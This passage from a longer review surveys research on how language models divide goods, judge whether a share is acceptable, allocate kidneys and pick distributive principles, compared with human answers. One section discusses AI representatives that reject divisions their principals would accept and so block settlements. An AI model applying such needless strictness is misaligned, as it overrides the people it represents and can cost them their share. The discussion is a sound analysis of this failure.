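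It is well established that GPT-4o and Claude fail to find equal divisions, and this probably explains most of their missing answers. They pick an equal division when a menu already includes one, but this doesn't show that they weigh equality against other things as people do, and the fifth problem suggests that they don't.

### Random problems and real ones

Ten problems designed as puzzles can't show how a model would behave in general. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) uses tens of thousands of randomly generated problems, with two to ten people and up to five goods per person. It covers GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same generation. Every good had to go to someone, and the models were instructed to return only the division, without reasoning.

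The values no longer added up to the same total for everyone. In the standard setting, with five people and 15 goods, one person's total could be as low as 450 and another's as high as 1,050. This makes the criteria conflict more, because if one person's values are higher for almost every good, maximising total welfare means giving that person almost everything.

Cookson and colleagues measured fairness mainly by a weaker form of envy-freeness, which ignores any envy that would disappear if one good were removed from the other person's bundle. A division that meets this standard scores 100 per cent. A score of 50 per cent means that someone values their own bundle only half as much as another person's, even after the good that most reduces the envy is removed. For comparison, the researchers used an algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's payoffs, which is zero if anyone gets nothing.

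| | Fairness score | Share of the highest possible total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Product algorithm | 100% | 86% |

Every division the algorithm made met the fairness standard, but total welfare was 6 to 8 points lower than under the models' divisions. As the differences between people's totals grew, the models' fairness scores fell quickly while the total welfare from their divisions stayed high. When there were exactly as many goods as people, the models instead tended to give each person one good, even where that was inefficient.

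Describing the goods as heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams made little difference. Listing the values good by good, instead of person by person, raised total welfare for Claude and Gemini. Cookson and colleagues suggest that such a list makes it easier to spot who values each good most, which again makes it hard to tell a preference from a convenient method. (Their introduction and their results disagree on whether the change also made these models' divisions fairer.)

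Another of their tests supports the view that the models favour certain goals without being told to. When the prompt asked for the weak form of envy-freeness by name, the divisions became fairer, but they still got worse as people's totals diverged. When the prompt posed the identical task as pure mathematics, without mentioning fairness or sharing goods, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini stayed stable, while Claude still favoured efficiency. The search was equally hard in both versions, so the wording of the first must have drawn GPT-4o and Gemini towards efficiency.

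This doesn't contradict the results on equal divisions, because an equal division is harder to find. People can always reach the weak form of envy-freeness by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining good, but a perfectly equal division may not exist, and finding one that does requires a search. A model could therefore be able to reach weak envy-freeness but give it up for efficiency, and still be unable to find an equal division.

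An earlier draft of the study, *Don't Try This at Home* by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, suggests that the models may be incompetent after all. It drew everyone's random values from the same range, 0 to 10. The product algorithm outperformed all three models, and on large problems GPT-4o and Gemini fell well short of it even in total welfare, although maximizing total welfare only requires giving each good to the person who values it most. In the later data, one person often has the highest values for all the goods, which may have made high totals easier to reach.

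The models did much better on fairness on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website where people divide goods by spreading 1,000 points over them. Most of these problems were small, typically with three people, and everyone had the same number of points. This result is more relevant to a family dividing an estate, although Spliddit's own algorithm always meets the weak form of envy-freeness. Cookson and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they could show how the models trade off the criteria but not whether people would do so differently.

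### Newer models and longer reasoning

In a later test, *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), models choose who receives resources and are scored on both the equality of the result and the return on those resources. GPT-5, OpenAI's model from August 2025, did worse overall than DeepSeek-V3, an open model that ranks lower as a general assistant. According to the paper, the top general-purpose models relied more on the labels recipients had at the start, while DeepSeek-V3 responded to the returns recipients produced.

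The same benchmark tested the effect of less reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3 had to limit its explanation to one sentence, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. This fits the two earlier studies. Cookson and colleagues had allowed no reasoning, and when Hosseini and Khanna required an immediate answer in the fixed format, several models more often gave each good to whoever valued it most. Some of the apparent preference for efficiency may therefore come from answering with too little reasoning.

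None of these studies gave the Bonn problems to a model trained to reason at length. Cookson and colleagues left OpenAI's first such models out of their draft because of the cost. Han and colleagues asked which fairness criteria best explain how models judge a division, which is a different task from producing one. A model that can write and run a short program could list all 256 divisions of the sixth problem and easily find the equal one. It would then have to choose a division, as GPT-4o and Claude did from the menu. In the fifth problem, those two chose 45 for everyone over a division that gave all three people more.

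## Judging one's own share

The planners in the previous tests received nothing. When a family divides an estate, each heir also has to decide whether to accept their share, and an AI representative could make that decision for them. Han and colleagues used a story about pirates to test how closely models match people in this role.

Four pirates have found a treasure of ten items. The model takes the place of one of them, who values the items as follows.

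| Trophy | Diamond | Radio | Stone bust | Basketball | Jacket | Treasure map | Necklace | Silver brick | Rum barrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 38 | 32 | 31 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

This pirate values the whole treasure at 236 and gets the trophy and the jacket, which are worth 73 together. The other three pirates split the rest. The model then has to answer yes or no to "Do you find your share acceptable?"

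The pirate's bundle is worth 73, more than an equal share of 59 (a quarter of 236). Whether the pirate has reason to envy anyone depends on how the others split the remaining items. The pirate would value a bundle with the diamond, the radio and the stone bust at 101, and so would envy whoever held it. But the others could instead hold bundles that the pirate values at 69, 62 and 32, which would give no reason for envy.

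### What counts as enough

A division is proportional if each of the n people gets at least an nth of the total, by their own values:

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M) / n

where Aᵢ is person i's bundle and M is all the goods. Every envy-free division of all the goods is also proportional, because someone who values no other bundle above their own has at least an average bundle. The reverse isn't true, as the bundle worth 101 shows.

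Sometimes no division meets either standard. If four people want a single diamond, three of them get nothing. Researchers have therefore defined weaker criteria.

The maximin share is what a person could guarantee themselves by sorting the goods into n piles, knowing that they would get the worst one:

MMSᵢ = max over all ways to make n piles T₁, …, Tₙ of minⱼ vᵢ(Tⱼ)

The maximin share uses only one person's values, unlike the Rawlsian maximin rule. Our pirate's maximin share is 55. One way to reach it is to put the trophy with the necklace, the brick and the barrel (55), the diamond with the map (58), the bust with the basketball (61), and the radio with the jacket (62). No other way of sorting the items does better. Seven of them are worth 20 or more. If three of those go into one pile, that pile is worth at least 80, so the other three piles average at most 52. Otherwise some pile has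 only one of the seven, and it is worth at most 55, the value of the trophy, the most valuable item, together with all three small items. The maximin share can never exceed the proportional share, because the worst of four piles can't be worth more than a quarter of the total.

A share is proportional "up to one good" if adding a single item from someone else's bundle would bring it to at least a quarter of the total. This can be a very low bar. A pirate with only the map and the rum barrel has 21 out of 236, but the share passes because adding the trophy would bring it to 64, above the required 59.

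Cookson and colleagues scored planners on envy-freeness up to one good, a weak form of envy-freeness. A share passes if every bundle worth more to its holder would stop being worth more once a single item was removed. In another of the prompts, the treasure is worth 241, the pirate's share is worth 58, and the other bundles are worth 17, 73 and 93. The bundle worth 93 would be worth 53 without its diamond, and the one worth 73 would be worth 25 without its silver brick, so this share passes too. No item is actually removed, so the pirate still has 58 while someone else has 93. *Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2022) adds that each pair of people may need to ignore a different item. In the worst case the group would have to ignore every item between them, so the criterion can guarantee little overall.

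Some division always meets the two "up to one good" criteria, and a program can find it quickly, but neither proportionality nor the maximin share can be guaranteed for everyone.

### The same questions for people and models

The human answers come from *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* by Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025). In spring 2024 they recruited 150 workers in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Each worker judged ten divisions of a pirate treasure for a flat payment of one dollar. The questionnaire had five versions, each answered by 30 people.

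| Bundles shown | Values shown | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| Everyone's | Own | Is your share acceptable? |
| Everyone's | Own | Keep your share or swap? |
| Everyone's | Own and others' | Is your share acceptable? |
| Everyone's | Own and others' | Keep your share or swap? |

Han and colleagues paired each of the 150 people with a simulated participant, which answered the same ten questions in the same order, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. They counted a decision to keep the share as accepting it.

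The first column of figures below shows how often each of the seven models gave the same answer as the participant. The other columns show the percentage of shares accepted under each criterion. In the categories for the maximin share and for proportionality up to one good, the participant always had less than a quarter of the total.

| | Match with person | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Proportional up to one good | Envy-free up to one good |
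|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 81 | 66 | 46 | 48 | 39 |
| Phi-4-14B | 67 | 97 | 64 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63 | 82 | 58 | 42 | 42 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 94 | 55 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61 | 100 | 47 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 96 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56 | 74 | 41 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55 | 94 | 53 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, matched people's judgments better than GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the test, and the gap is too large to be chance. Neither greater size nor more reasoning reliably improved the match. All the models agreed with people most often when the share was very large or very small, where people also agreed with one another.

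Even Phi-4's 67 per cent is lower than the score from giving the most common answer in each version. Hosseini and colleagues calculated that always accepting the share, or always swapping when the question offered a swap, would have predicted about 71 per cent of people's decisions without considering the treasure. A logistic regression on features such as the size of the share and the gain from the best swap predicted 79 per cent. The comparison is not exact, because the regression learned from other people's answers to the questionnaire, which the language models had not seen, and the models may also have had to name the right pirate to swap with. Still, anyone who already has such answers would do better with the regression.

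### Where people and models draw the line

When participants saw only their own bundle, they accepted 80 per cent of the shares that were proportional, met the maximin share or were proportional up to one good. They rejected most shares just below the maximin share, so their threshold seems to have been roughly there. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a threshold of exactly a quarter of the total value, accepting nearly all the proportional shares in this version and almost none of the others. In the example, they would probably accept a share worth 59 and refuse one worth 58.

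Unlike the other models, DeepSeek-70B, a Llama model further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, accepted the weaker criteria about as often as people did. But it also refused 30 per cent of the shares worth more than half the treasure, which people almost always accepted. Some of its apparent leniency may therefore be inconsistency.

People and the stricter models differ mostly in how often they call a share acceptable, and less in how often they would swap it. When all the bundles were visible, people called 73 per cent of shares acceptable, while GPT-5.6-Terra called 30 per cent acceptable. When the question offered a swap, people kept their share 31 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 26 per cent.

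The participants' comments show that they didn't all apply the same test. One was satisfied "as long as I received more than 25% of the total", which is the rule the stricter models followed. Others objected to large gaps between the pirates' shares, and several noted that a share could be acceptable to them without being fair to the whole crew. A model that applies the 25% rule to everyone represents only the first person well.

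### Swapping bundles

In the version that showed the other pirates' values and offered a swap, participants could see who would gain. Han and colleagues call a swap selfish if only the participant benefits, selfless if the other pirate benefits and the participant loses, and mutually beneficial if neither ends up worse off. The table shows the percentage of times people and models made each kind of swap when it was available.

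| | Selfish | Mutually beneficial | Selfless |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 48 | 17 |
| Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra | 99 | 85 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 83 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 79 | 85 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 80 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35 | 85 | 0 |

Han and colleagues link the results in the middle column to earlier evidence that models give more weight than people do to Pareto optimality, that is, to not leaving gains unused. For most of the models, self-interest explains these results just as well. A model that always took the bundle it valued most would make nearly every selfish swap and also most of the mutually beneficial ones. DeepSeek-R1, however, made most of the mutually beneficial swaps but only about a third of the selfish ones, so its choices do seem to have depended on whether the other pirate would lose.

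The share of mutually beneficial swaps that people made depends partly on how such swaps are defined. Hosseini and colleagues counted only swaps that left both pirates strictly better off, and found that people made 19 out of 35, or 54 per cent. The models still made more, but there were few cases.

Some of the selfless swaps were probably deliberate. People made seven of the 41 that were possible. When they were offered a swap but could not see the other pirates' values, they gave up value in only eight of 289 possible cases. If that is roughly how often people choose a worse bundle by accident, accidents would explain about one of the seven selfless swaps. However, being generous did not reduce anyone's earnings, since the pay was fixed and nobody took home any treasure. The same people might give away less of a real inheritance.

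### How the question changes the criterion

Han and colleagues also examined the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4 wrote before answering. They had another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, label the main criterion in each of the 4,500 responses. The criterion depended mostly on the question and the information in the prompt, unless the division was envy-free.

- When the model saw only its own bundle, it usually checked whether the share was at least a quarter of the total. This was the main criterion in 75 to 100 per cent of responses, depending on the model.
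- When it saw all the bundles and had to say whether its share was acceptable, it used proportionality in 28 to 47 per cent of responses if it knew only its own values. If it also knew the others' values, it compared bundles and looked for envy in 56 to 95 per cent.
- When the question offered a swap, it mostly considered only its own gain (65 to 97 per cent).

Some of the shift from proportionality to envy is to be expected, because a model can't check for envy without seeing the other bundles. The sample prompts that include the others' values also leave out the total value of the treasure, which the other prompts include. A model that has the total can divide it by four. Without the total, it has to add up four bundles first, and comparing the bundles directly is easier. The shift may therefore be due to whether the prompt included the total.

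Envy-free divisions were the exception, because the models' reasoning referred to the absence of envy whatever the question. This result is less certain than the others because the labelling prompt for GPT-OSS-120B included the criterion each division met, which could have influenced the labels. When Han and colleagues repeated the labelling with DeepSeek-R1, it sometimes gave the criterion the division met instead of the one in the response. The two sets of labels agreed 77.5 per cent of the time.

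The same changes affected the models' answers, but not always in the same direction as people's. Among shares that were proportional or met one of the two weaker threshold criteria, seeing everyone's bundles raised people's acceptance from 80 to 86 per cent and Phi-4's from 36 to 69 per cent. GPT-5.6-Terra's fell from 33 to 19 per cent, because some proportional shares turned out to be smaller than someone else's. Asking about a swap instead of acceptability lowered acceptance for people and most models, but raised DeepSeek-R1's from 25 to 46 per cent.

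Two smaller changes in wording also led the models to accept fewer divisions: using "fair" instead of "acceptable", and asking about the whole allocation instead of the participant's share. Someone who wants a model to apply a particular criterion can avoid much of this effect by stating the criterion, preferably as pure mathematics, which worked best when Cookson and colleagues tested planners.

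Han and colleagues also replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors and refugees, and the treasure with prizes and relief supplies. They report that the overall pattern held, but some answers changed a great deal. Where participants saw only their own bundle, Phi-4 accepted every proportional share of the treasure but only 27 per cent of the proportional shares of relief supplies. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 7 per cent of shares at the maximin level when dividing treasure and 43 per cent when dividing relief supplies.

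A one-sentence persona could change the answers of even the strictest models. When the prompt described a generous person, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 35 per cent of shares at the maximin level, up from none. It also accepted only 37 per cent of shares worth more than half the total, down from all of them, perhaps because a generous person would not want to take so much. With a selfish persona, Phi-4 accepted 3 per cent of proportional shares instead of all. A description of the person can therefore adjust how large a share a model requires, but a careless description can adjust it in the wrong direction.

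### Training on the human answers

Han and colleagues tried to make Phi-4 and Gemma 3 answer more like people by fine-tuning them on 1,190 of the human answers. They then tested both models on the 310 answers to questions not in the training data. The prompts in this test left out the earlier questions and answers.

Phi-4's match with people rose from 46 to 73 per cent. In the two acceptability versions that showed all the bundles, its answer was now yes for every share, so its match rates of 79.5 and 64.2 per cent were just the percentages of people who had answered yes. Gemma's match fell from 56 to 50 per cent overall and to below 20 per cent on the swap questions. Giving the most common human answer to each question would have scored 81 per cent.

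Phi-4's improvement probably looks larger than it was. Before training, it matched only 5.7 per cent of the answers in one version, although always answering no would have matched 36 per cent. Han and colleagues say it mostly answered no, but that can't explain such a low score. The score may include answers that the researchers' program couldn't use.

They conclude that there is too little data to teach a model how people's judgments differ. The 1,500 answers cover 372 different questions, or about four people per question. With so few people, even the most common answer to a question is uncertain. If four people each answered by tossing a coin, the most common result would still match 69 per cent of their answers on average. A study would have to ask many more people about the same divisions to separate real disagreement from chance. It would also need people from other countries, since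 ideas of a fair share may differ outside North America.

### The cost of a stricter standard

Han and colleagues argue that a representative that holds out for more harms the people it represents, though it may seem safe because it never settles for too little. A model that insists on an exact standard may reject a division that everyone involved would have accepted, and it is most likely to do so when no division meets the standard for everyone. If four heirs must all agree, one such model can block the settlement.

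The pirate whose share is worth 58 out of 241 has about 2 less than a quarter, which would be 60.25, but could lose much more by refusing. Suppose that after a refusal the pirates either agree on a division that gives this one 61, or fail to agree and get nothing. Refusing is then better on average only if they are more than 95 per cent likely to agree. A person would probably consider that risk, but a model that only compares 58 with 60.25 does not take it into account.

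There is also a case for strictness, because someone known to refuse poor offers may get better ones. Researchers study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked representative samples totalling 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to rate how socially appropriate various moves were. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common rating. They rated a refusal by a language model acting for someone as no less appropriate than the same refusal by a person. A tough AI representative might therefore cause no more offence than a tough human one. But the ratings don't show whether the person it acts for would have wanted to refuse.

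People may also accept too little. Gabriel warns that preferences adapt to circumstances, so someone used to getting less may call a poor share acceptable. A stricter representative could protect that person, but it would be acting as a trustee and would need evidence that this particular person was settling for too little. A rule that rejects 58 and accepts 61 for everybody doesn't provide that evidence. A delegate should use the person's own threshold, which it could find out by asking what they would accept and how much they would risk for more.

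The experiment supports the argument about harm only indirectly. The prompts didn't specify what would happen after a refusal, so neither the people nor the models had to weigh refusing against the risk of getting nothing. The stricter models might accept more often if the prompt included that risk. People might refuse more often if the goods were their grandmother's jewellery instead of an imaginary barrel of rum.

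## Need, merit and who comes first

In the treasure and inheritance problems, the model's only information about people was how much each good was worth to them. Under most theories of justice, a fair division depends on other facts too. Suppose four families want the last available flat, and each values it at 100 points. One lives in a damp basement and has the greatest need. Another has spent years repairing the building and may deserve a reward. A third gambled away its rent, and some people would hold it responsible for losing its last home. The fourth belongs to a group that landlords turned away for decades, and the city may want to make up for that disadvantage.

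### The same fruit divided twice

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On dividing justly*, tested whether such differences change what people consider fair. Two men, Jones and Smith, have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. In one version, they want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of it from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. The other version is about taste and uses the same numbers, in cents instead of milligrams. Jones detests avocados and would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either.

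The vitamin version went to 163 people and the taste version to 122. They picked the most just of five divisions.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Worth to Jones and Smith | Chosen as a need | Chosen as a taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 and 600 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 and 900 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 and 800 | 82% | 28% |
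| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 and 750 | 8% | 24% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 and 600 | 2% | 35% |

When the fruit met a need, most people gave both men the same amount of the vitamin. When it was a matter of taste, the most popular choice was the division with the highest total, which gives all the grapefruit to the man who likes it more.

The gap widened when Smith got less out of each fruit. If he absorbed only 20 milligrams from each, Jones had to give up four more grapefruit to keep the two men equal, at 400 milligrams each. Again 82 per cent chose the equal division. When Smith would instead pay only 20 cents for each fruit, just 6 per cent chose it, and 47 per cent gave Jones all the grapefruit. People were far more willing to compensate Smith for poor digestion than for a weak taste for the fruit. But when Smith absorbed only 9.1 milligrams from each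 fruit, the equal division left Jones with two grapefruit, and only 38 per cent chose it.

A rule that uses only the numbers must divide the fruit the same way in both versions. Yaari and Bar-Hillel consider this a major shortcoming of all nine rules they examined, including total welfare and the maximin rule. It also limits what the earlier planner tests can show, because a model could match the Bonn students on every table of values and still treat a patient's need for a drug like a preference for grapefruit.

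Merit is harder to define than need. Yaari and Bar-Hillel leave it off their list of reasons for unequal shares because calling someone deserving means little more than that something about them may justify a larger share. *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, a survey with similar grapefruit problems, starts from the old rule that people's shares should be proportional to some quality they have, and finds it very hard to make that rule more specific.

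### Two patients and one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models allocate a resource that can't be divided. Two patients need the only available kidney, and the one who doesn't get it will probably die within a year. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1.

The main test described each patient by age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependent children. Nine of the 14 pairs of patients differed in only one of these, and the other five differed in two or more. The human answers came from an earlier study that used the same pairs. Each model answered the full series 60 times.

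Most people favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, and the models generally did too when patients differed only in age or only in drinking. The models matched people less closely on the number of children. Most people favoured patients with more children, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more children when nothing else differed, but departed from the human majority when age and drinking differed as well. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people consider the patient's family as well as the patient, and that some models treat the family as less relevant.

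The models also disagreed with one another. Given a 32-year-old patient with two children and an 18-year-old with none, neither of whom drinks, DeepSeek-V3 chose the 18-year-old all 60 times, while Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the parent in 83 per cent of its answers. In another pair, both patients are 32, but one has one child and takes one drink a day, while the other has two children and takes two. DeepSeek-V3 chose the parent of two in 90 per cent of its answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the lighter drinker.

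A second test compared the effects of age and drinking more directly. It combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health into eight patients, and compared every pair. Age mattered more to people than drinking did. The table shows how often each model chose each of two patients, both without other health problems, across all the comparisons that included that patient.

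| | 30 years old, five drinks a day | 70 years old, one drink a month |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 68% |

Only the DeepSeek models clearly had the same order of priorities as people. The models' priorities could also change with the prompt. In the main runs, each prompt included the model's earlier answers. When the researchers left those out, GPT-4o and Claude put age first instead.

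The choices also don't show why drinking matters to people. Some may think that a heavy drinker deserves the kidney less, and others that the new kidney won't last as long. The prompt included the fact that the operation almost always succeeds, but not how long the kidney would work. A representative that has learned only to prefer lighter drinkers can't distinguish these two groups, and it would misrepresent one of them when a patient gave up drinking years ago.

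### What a few thousand examples changed

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models on choices by 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained the models on each person's first 30 choices, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, rose from 58 to 77 per cent, and the other three reached between 69 and 74. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a short series of yes-or-no questions, scored 78 per cent after training on the same data.

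The training examples described the patients but not the person choosing, so the model could learn only the group's usual answer.

To see whether a model could learn one person's values, Dickerson and colleagues put 20 of that person's decisions into the prompt and had larger models predict the other 20. The examples hardly helped. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with 64 per cent correct, but it scored the same without the examples, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 60 to 54 per cent with them. A small neural network trained separately on each person's 20 decisions reached 82 per cent, so the decisions contained information that the larger models made little use of. Keswani and colleagues found that people often change their own answers to such questions, so there may not be much room to improve on 82 per cent.

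### Choosing the rules before knowing one's place

Kidney cases compare individual patients, but a society can also choose a general principle for everyone. In a 1992 book, Frohlich and Oppenheimer described their experiment based on Rawls's veil of ignorance. Groups of five students had to agree on a principle for distributing income without knowing which income class they would be in. A random draw then assigned the classes, and the students received real money in proportion to their incomes.

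They could choose among four principles. In this invented example, each leads to a different society.

| Society | Poorest class | Average | Richest class | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | Highest average |
| B | 15,000 | 28,000 | 50,000 | Highest average, with nobody below 14,000 |
| C | 17,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 | Highest income for the poorest |
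| D | 13,000 | 26,000 | 32,000 | Highest average, with a gap of at most 20,000 |

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents told to behave like college students. The agents ranked the principles, tried them out in practice rounds, discussed them in turn and voted by secret ballot. In the main comparison, the agents ran on three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. The researchers also ran groups on three Chinese models (from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba) and three American ones (from OpenAI and xAI).

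| Principle agreed | People | Gemini | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest income for the poorest | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest average with a minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Groups | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

People and Gemini favoured the same principle. Deck and colleagues emphasise that the AI groups were more uniform and disagreed less. Only 3 of 33 AI groups failed to agree, against 7 of 34 human groups, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a difference between models is much stronger. In 14 groups, the Chinese models chose to maximise the income of the poorest, a principle that only one human group adopted.

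The personas' language also affected the results in a further test. Of 34 groups with English personas, 30 agreed on an average with a minimum, compared with 27 groups with Mandarin personas and 17 with Spanish ones. Fifteen of the Spanish groups reached no agreement. A city that used such agents to represent residents could get a different principle of justice if it switched supplier or translated the prompt.

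Even the match between Gemini and the students is weaker than it looks. The experiment is well known, so its result may have been in the models' training data. The agents also had no money at stake, only a balance in the prompt. And agreeing to set a minimum doesn't settle how high it should be. In the example, raising the minimum from 14,000 to 16,000 means the same principle selects Society C instead of B.

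### When the answer is to choose by lot

People sometimes prefer not to choose who gets a kidney. In another version of their test, Dickerson and colleagues added the option "Flip a coin". The models used it far less than people did, and DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a few others never used it when they could see their earlier answers. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin almost every time, but they also produced gibberish, so this is little evidence of moral doubt.

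After fine-tuning, the smaller models used the coin flip, but mostly in the wrong cases. With this third option available, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 45 to 66 per cent. However, more than 60 per cent of the trained models' coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had wanted a coin flip. Despite these errors, the total number of coin flips could still be about right.

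Other models make the opposite mistake. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In their kidney cases, one patient had no history of harmful behaviour, and the other drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly. On a five-point scale, people gave the second patient an average score of 4.42 for responsibility for the behaviour, and the models gave 4.43. Most people gave the kidney to the patient who was less to blame. The models mostly left the choice to chance and called it unfair to decide based on behaviour.

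Extended reasoning generally made the models hold patients more responsible, as people do, but if anything it made them favour a lottery more. Hosseini and colleagues take this as evidence of a stable moral commitment. The earlier kidney study suggests a narrower conclusion, since its models readily chose the lighter drinker. The two studies differed in their questions as well as their models. The earlier study listed each patient's drinks per day as a plain fact, while Hosseini and colleagues described giving the kidney to one patient because of the other's behaviour. Spelling out that reason may make a model refuse to act on it.

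AI representatives misrepresent people if they never choose a coin flip or always choose one, because choosing by lot is itself a view about who should get the kidney. Suppose 100 people consider two patients, Anna and Ben. Thirty-five choose Anna, 25 choose Ben and 40 want a coin flip. If the representatives never flip coins and give those 40 votes to Anna, the hospital sees a majority of 75 to 25 for her and doesn't see that a coin flip was the most common choice. If the representatives always choose a coin flip, they overrule the 60 people who saw a reason to choose one of the patients.

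The loss grows when the same kind of case recurs. A lottery gives each patient a chance every time, but always acting on a slight preference for one kind of patient shuts out the other kind entirely. In the second kidney test, the DeepSeek models never chose the 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer, whoever the other patient was.

People can also want a lottery for different reasons. Someone who thinks that Anna and Ben have equal claims would no longer want a coin toss if Ben became much sicker. Someone who can't decide might want to know more about both. Someone who believes that nobody may rank human lives would still want a coin toss whatever they learned. The philosopher John Broome has proposed a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim, so Anna might get a 60 per cent chance and Ben 40. A representative has to know which of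 these views the people it represents hold, and a ballot that lists only Anna and Ben can't record any of them.

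## Why the variety of human views is lost

Including a coin flip as an option on the ballot helps only if AI representatives choose it about as often as people do. In many of the tests so far, the representatives agreed with one another more than people did, even when the ballot included an option for every view. Some causes follow from arithmetic, while others are plausible explanations that researchers have only partly tested.

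### Taking the likeliest answer

A program that always takes a model's most likely answer erases minority views, as rounding the shareholders' votes did earlier. Even if the model correctly gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, a 60-40 split in people's views becomes 100-0 in the program's answers. Drawing answers at random according to those probabilities would restore the split on average.

More detailed descriptions of residents also help, because the model's most likely answer can then differ from person to person. But drawing answers at random reproduces the real split of views only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and training can distort them.

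### What preference training does to a split

Preference training, such as the reinforcement learning from human feedback described earlier, rewards a chatbot for high-scoring answers. It also includes a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, which is the chatbot as it was before this training. The best solution to this problem has an exact form, which *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) sets out:

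π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the answer's score, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model answers yes 60 per cent of the time, and yes scores 2β higher than no. Training multiplies the odds of yes by exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises them from 1.5 to about 11. The trained model therefore answers yes about 92 per cent of the time.

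This can happen even when the raters are far from unanimous. The earlier example with six raters in ten gave a score gap of about 0.4, which is 2β if β is 0.2. If the reference model is also split 60 to 40, the resulting chatbot is split 92 to 8. When β is 1, a formula in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) multiplies the two splits together, which gives 0.36 to 0.16, or a milder 69 to 31. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that without any penalty, the best solution is to give the highest-scoring answer every time.

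The formula doesn't determine which answer scores higher. If both score the same, the split stays at 60 to 40. If "no", the minority answer, scores 2β higher, its share rises to 83 per cent. Preference training therefore narrows opinion only when the scores favour answers that were already common, or favour a rare answer strongly enough to make it dominant. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour answers that were more probable under the starting model, even among equally correct ones. It also cites a study in which preference training made summaries less varied but didn't meaningfully change the variety of answers in instruction-following tasks.

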